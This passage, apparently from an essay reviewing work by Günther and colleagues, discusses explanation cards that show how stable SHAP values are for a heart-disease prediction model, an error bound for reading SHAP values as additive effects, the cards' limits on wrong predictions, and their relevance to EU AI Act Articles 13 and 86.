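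Their second card is for a doctor using SHAP with a model of heart disease. In one case, a plot of SHAP values for similar patients suggested that the predicted risk rose with age. But when the researchers raised the patient's age and kept everything else the same, the predicted risk fell, because the contributions of other features also depended on age. The card therefore plots the SHAP values of the 50 most similar patients and adds lines showing the largest and smallest changes in the prediction when age varies. If the lines are far apart, the doctor shouldn't use the plot to judge the effect of age.

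Günther and colleagues also prove when the SHAP values can be read as separate effects. Suppose that, for each of the *d* features, the variance of its SHAP value among similar patients with the same feature value averages at most ε. A model that adds up separate feature effects then matches the original model with a mean squared error of at most *d*²ε. This guarantee can be weak. With ten features whose SHAP values have a standard deviation of only 0.02, ε is 0.0004 and the bound is 0.04. That allows a typical error of 0.2, which is nearly as large as the whole contribution of a 43-year-old's age in the paper's example (−0.22).

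The cards apply to both right and wrong predictions, but they don't show which are wrong. Like ordinary SHAP values, they don't depend on the label, so the two men on the invented ward would get identical cards. A card could show that the explanation of a wrong prediction was perfectly stable. A very small region of stability could still be a useful warning, because a slight measurement error might then change the decision.

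Günther and colleagues suggest that the cards could help providers meet Article 13 and give deployers material for explanations under Article 86. They also argue that showing the limits of an explanation helps deployers understand the limits of the system's performance. This claim is doubtful, because a stable model can still be wrong. They leave it to future user studies to test whether the cards reduce misinterpretation.

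A provider could make the cards more informative about errors by adding outcomes. The heart-disease card already selects the 50 most similar patients, and the dataset records which of them were ill. The card could also show how many of the 50 the model misclassified, preferably using patients the model was not trained on. A doctor on the ward would then have the comparison described earlier, with similar past patients, in time to act on it.
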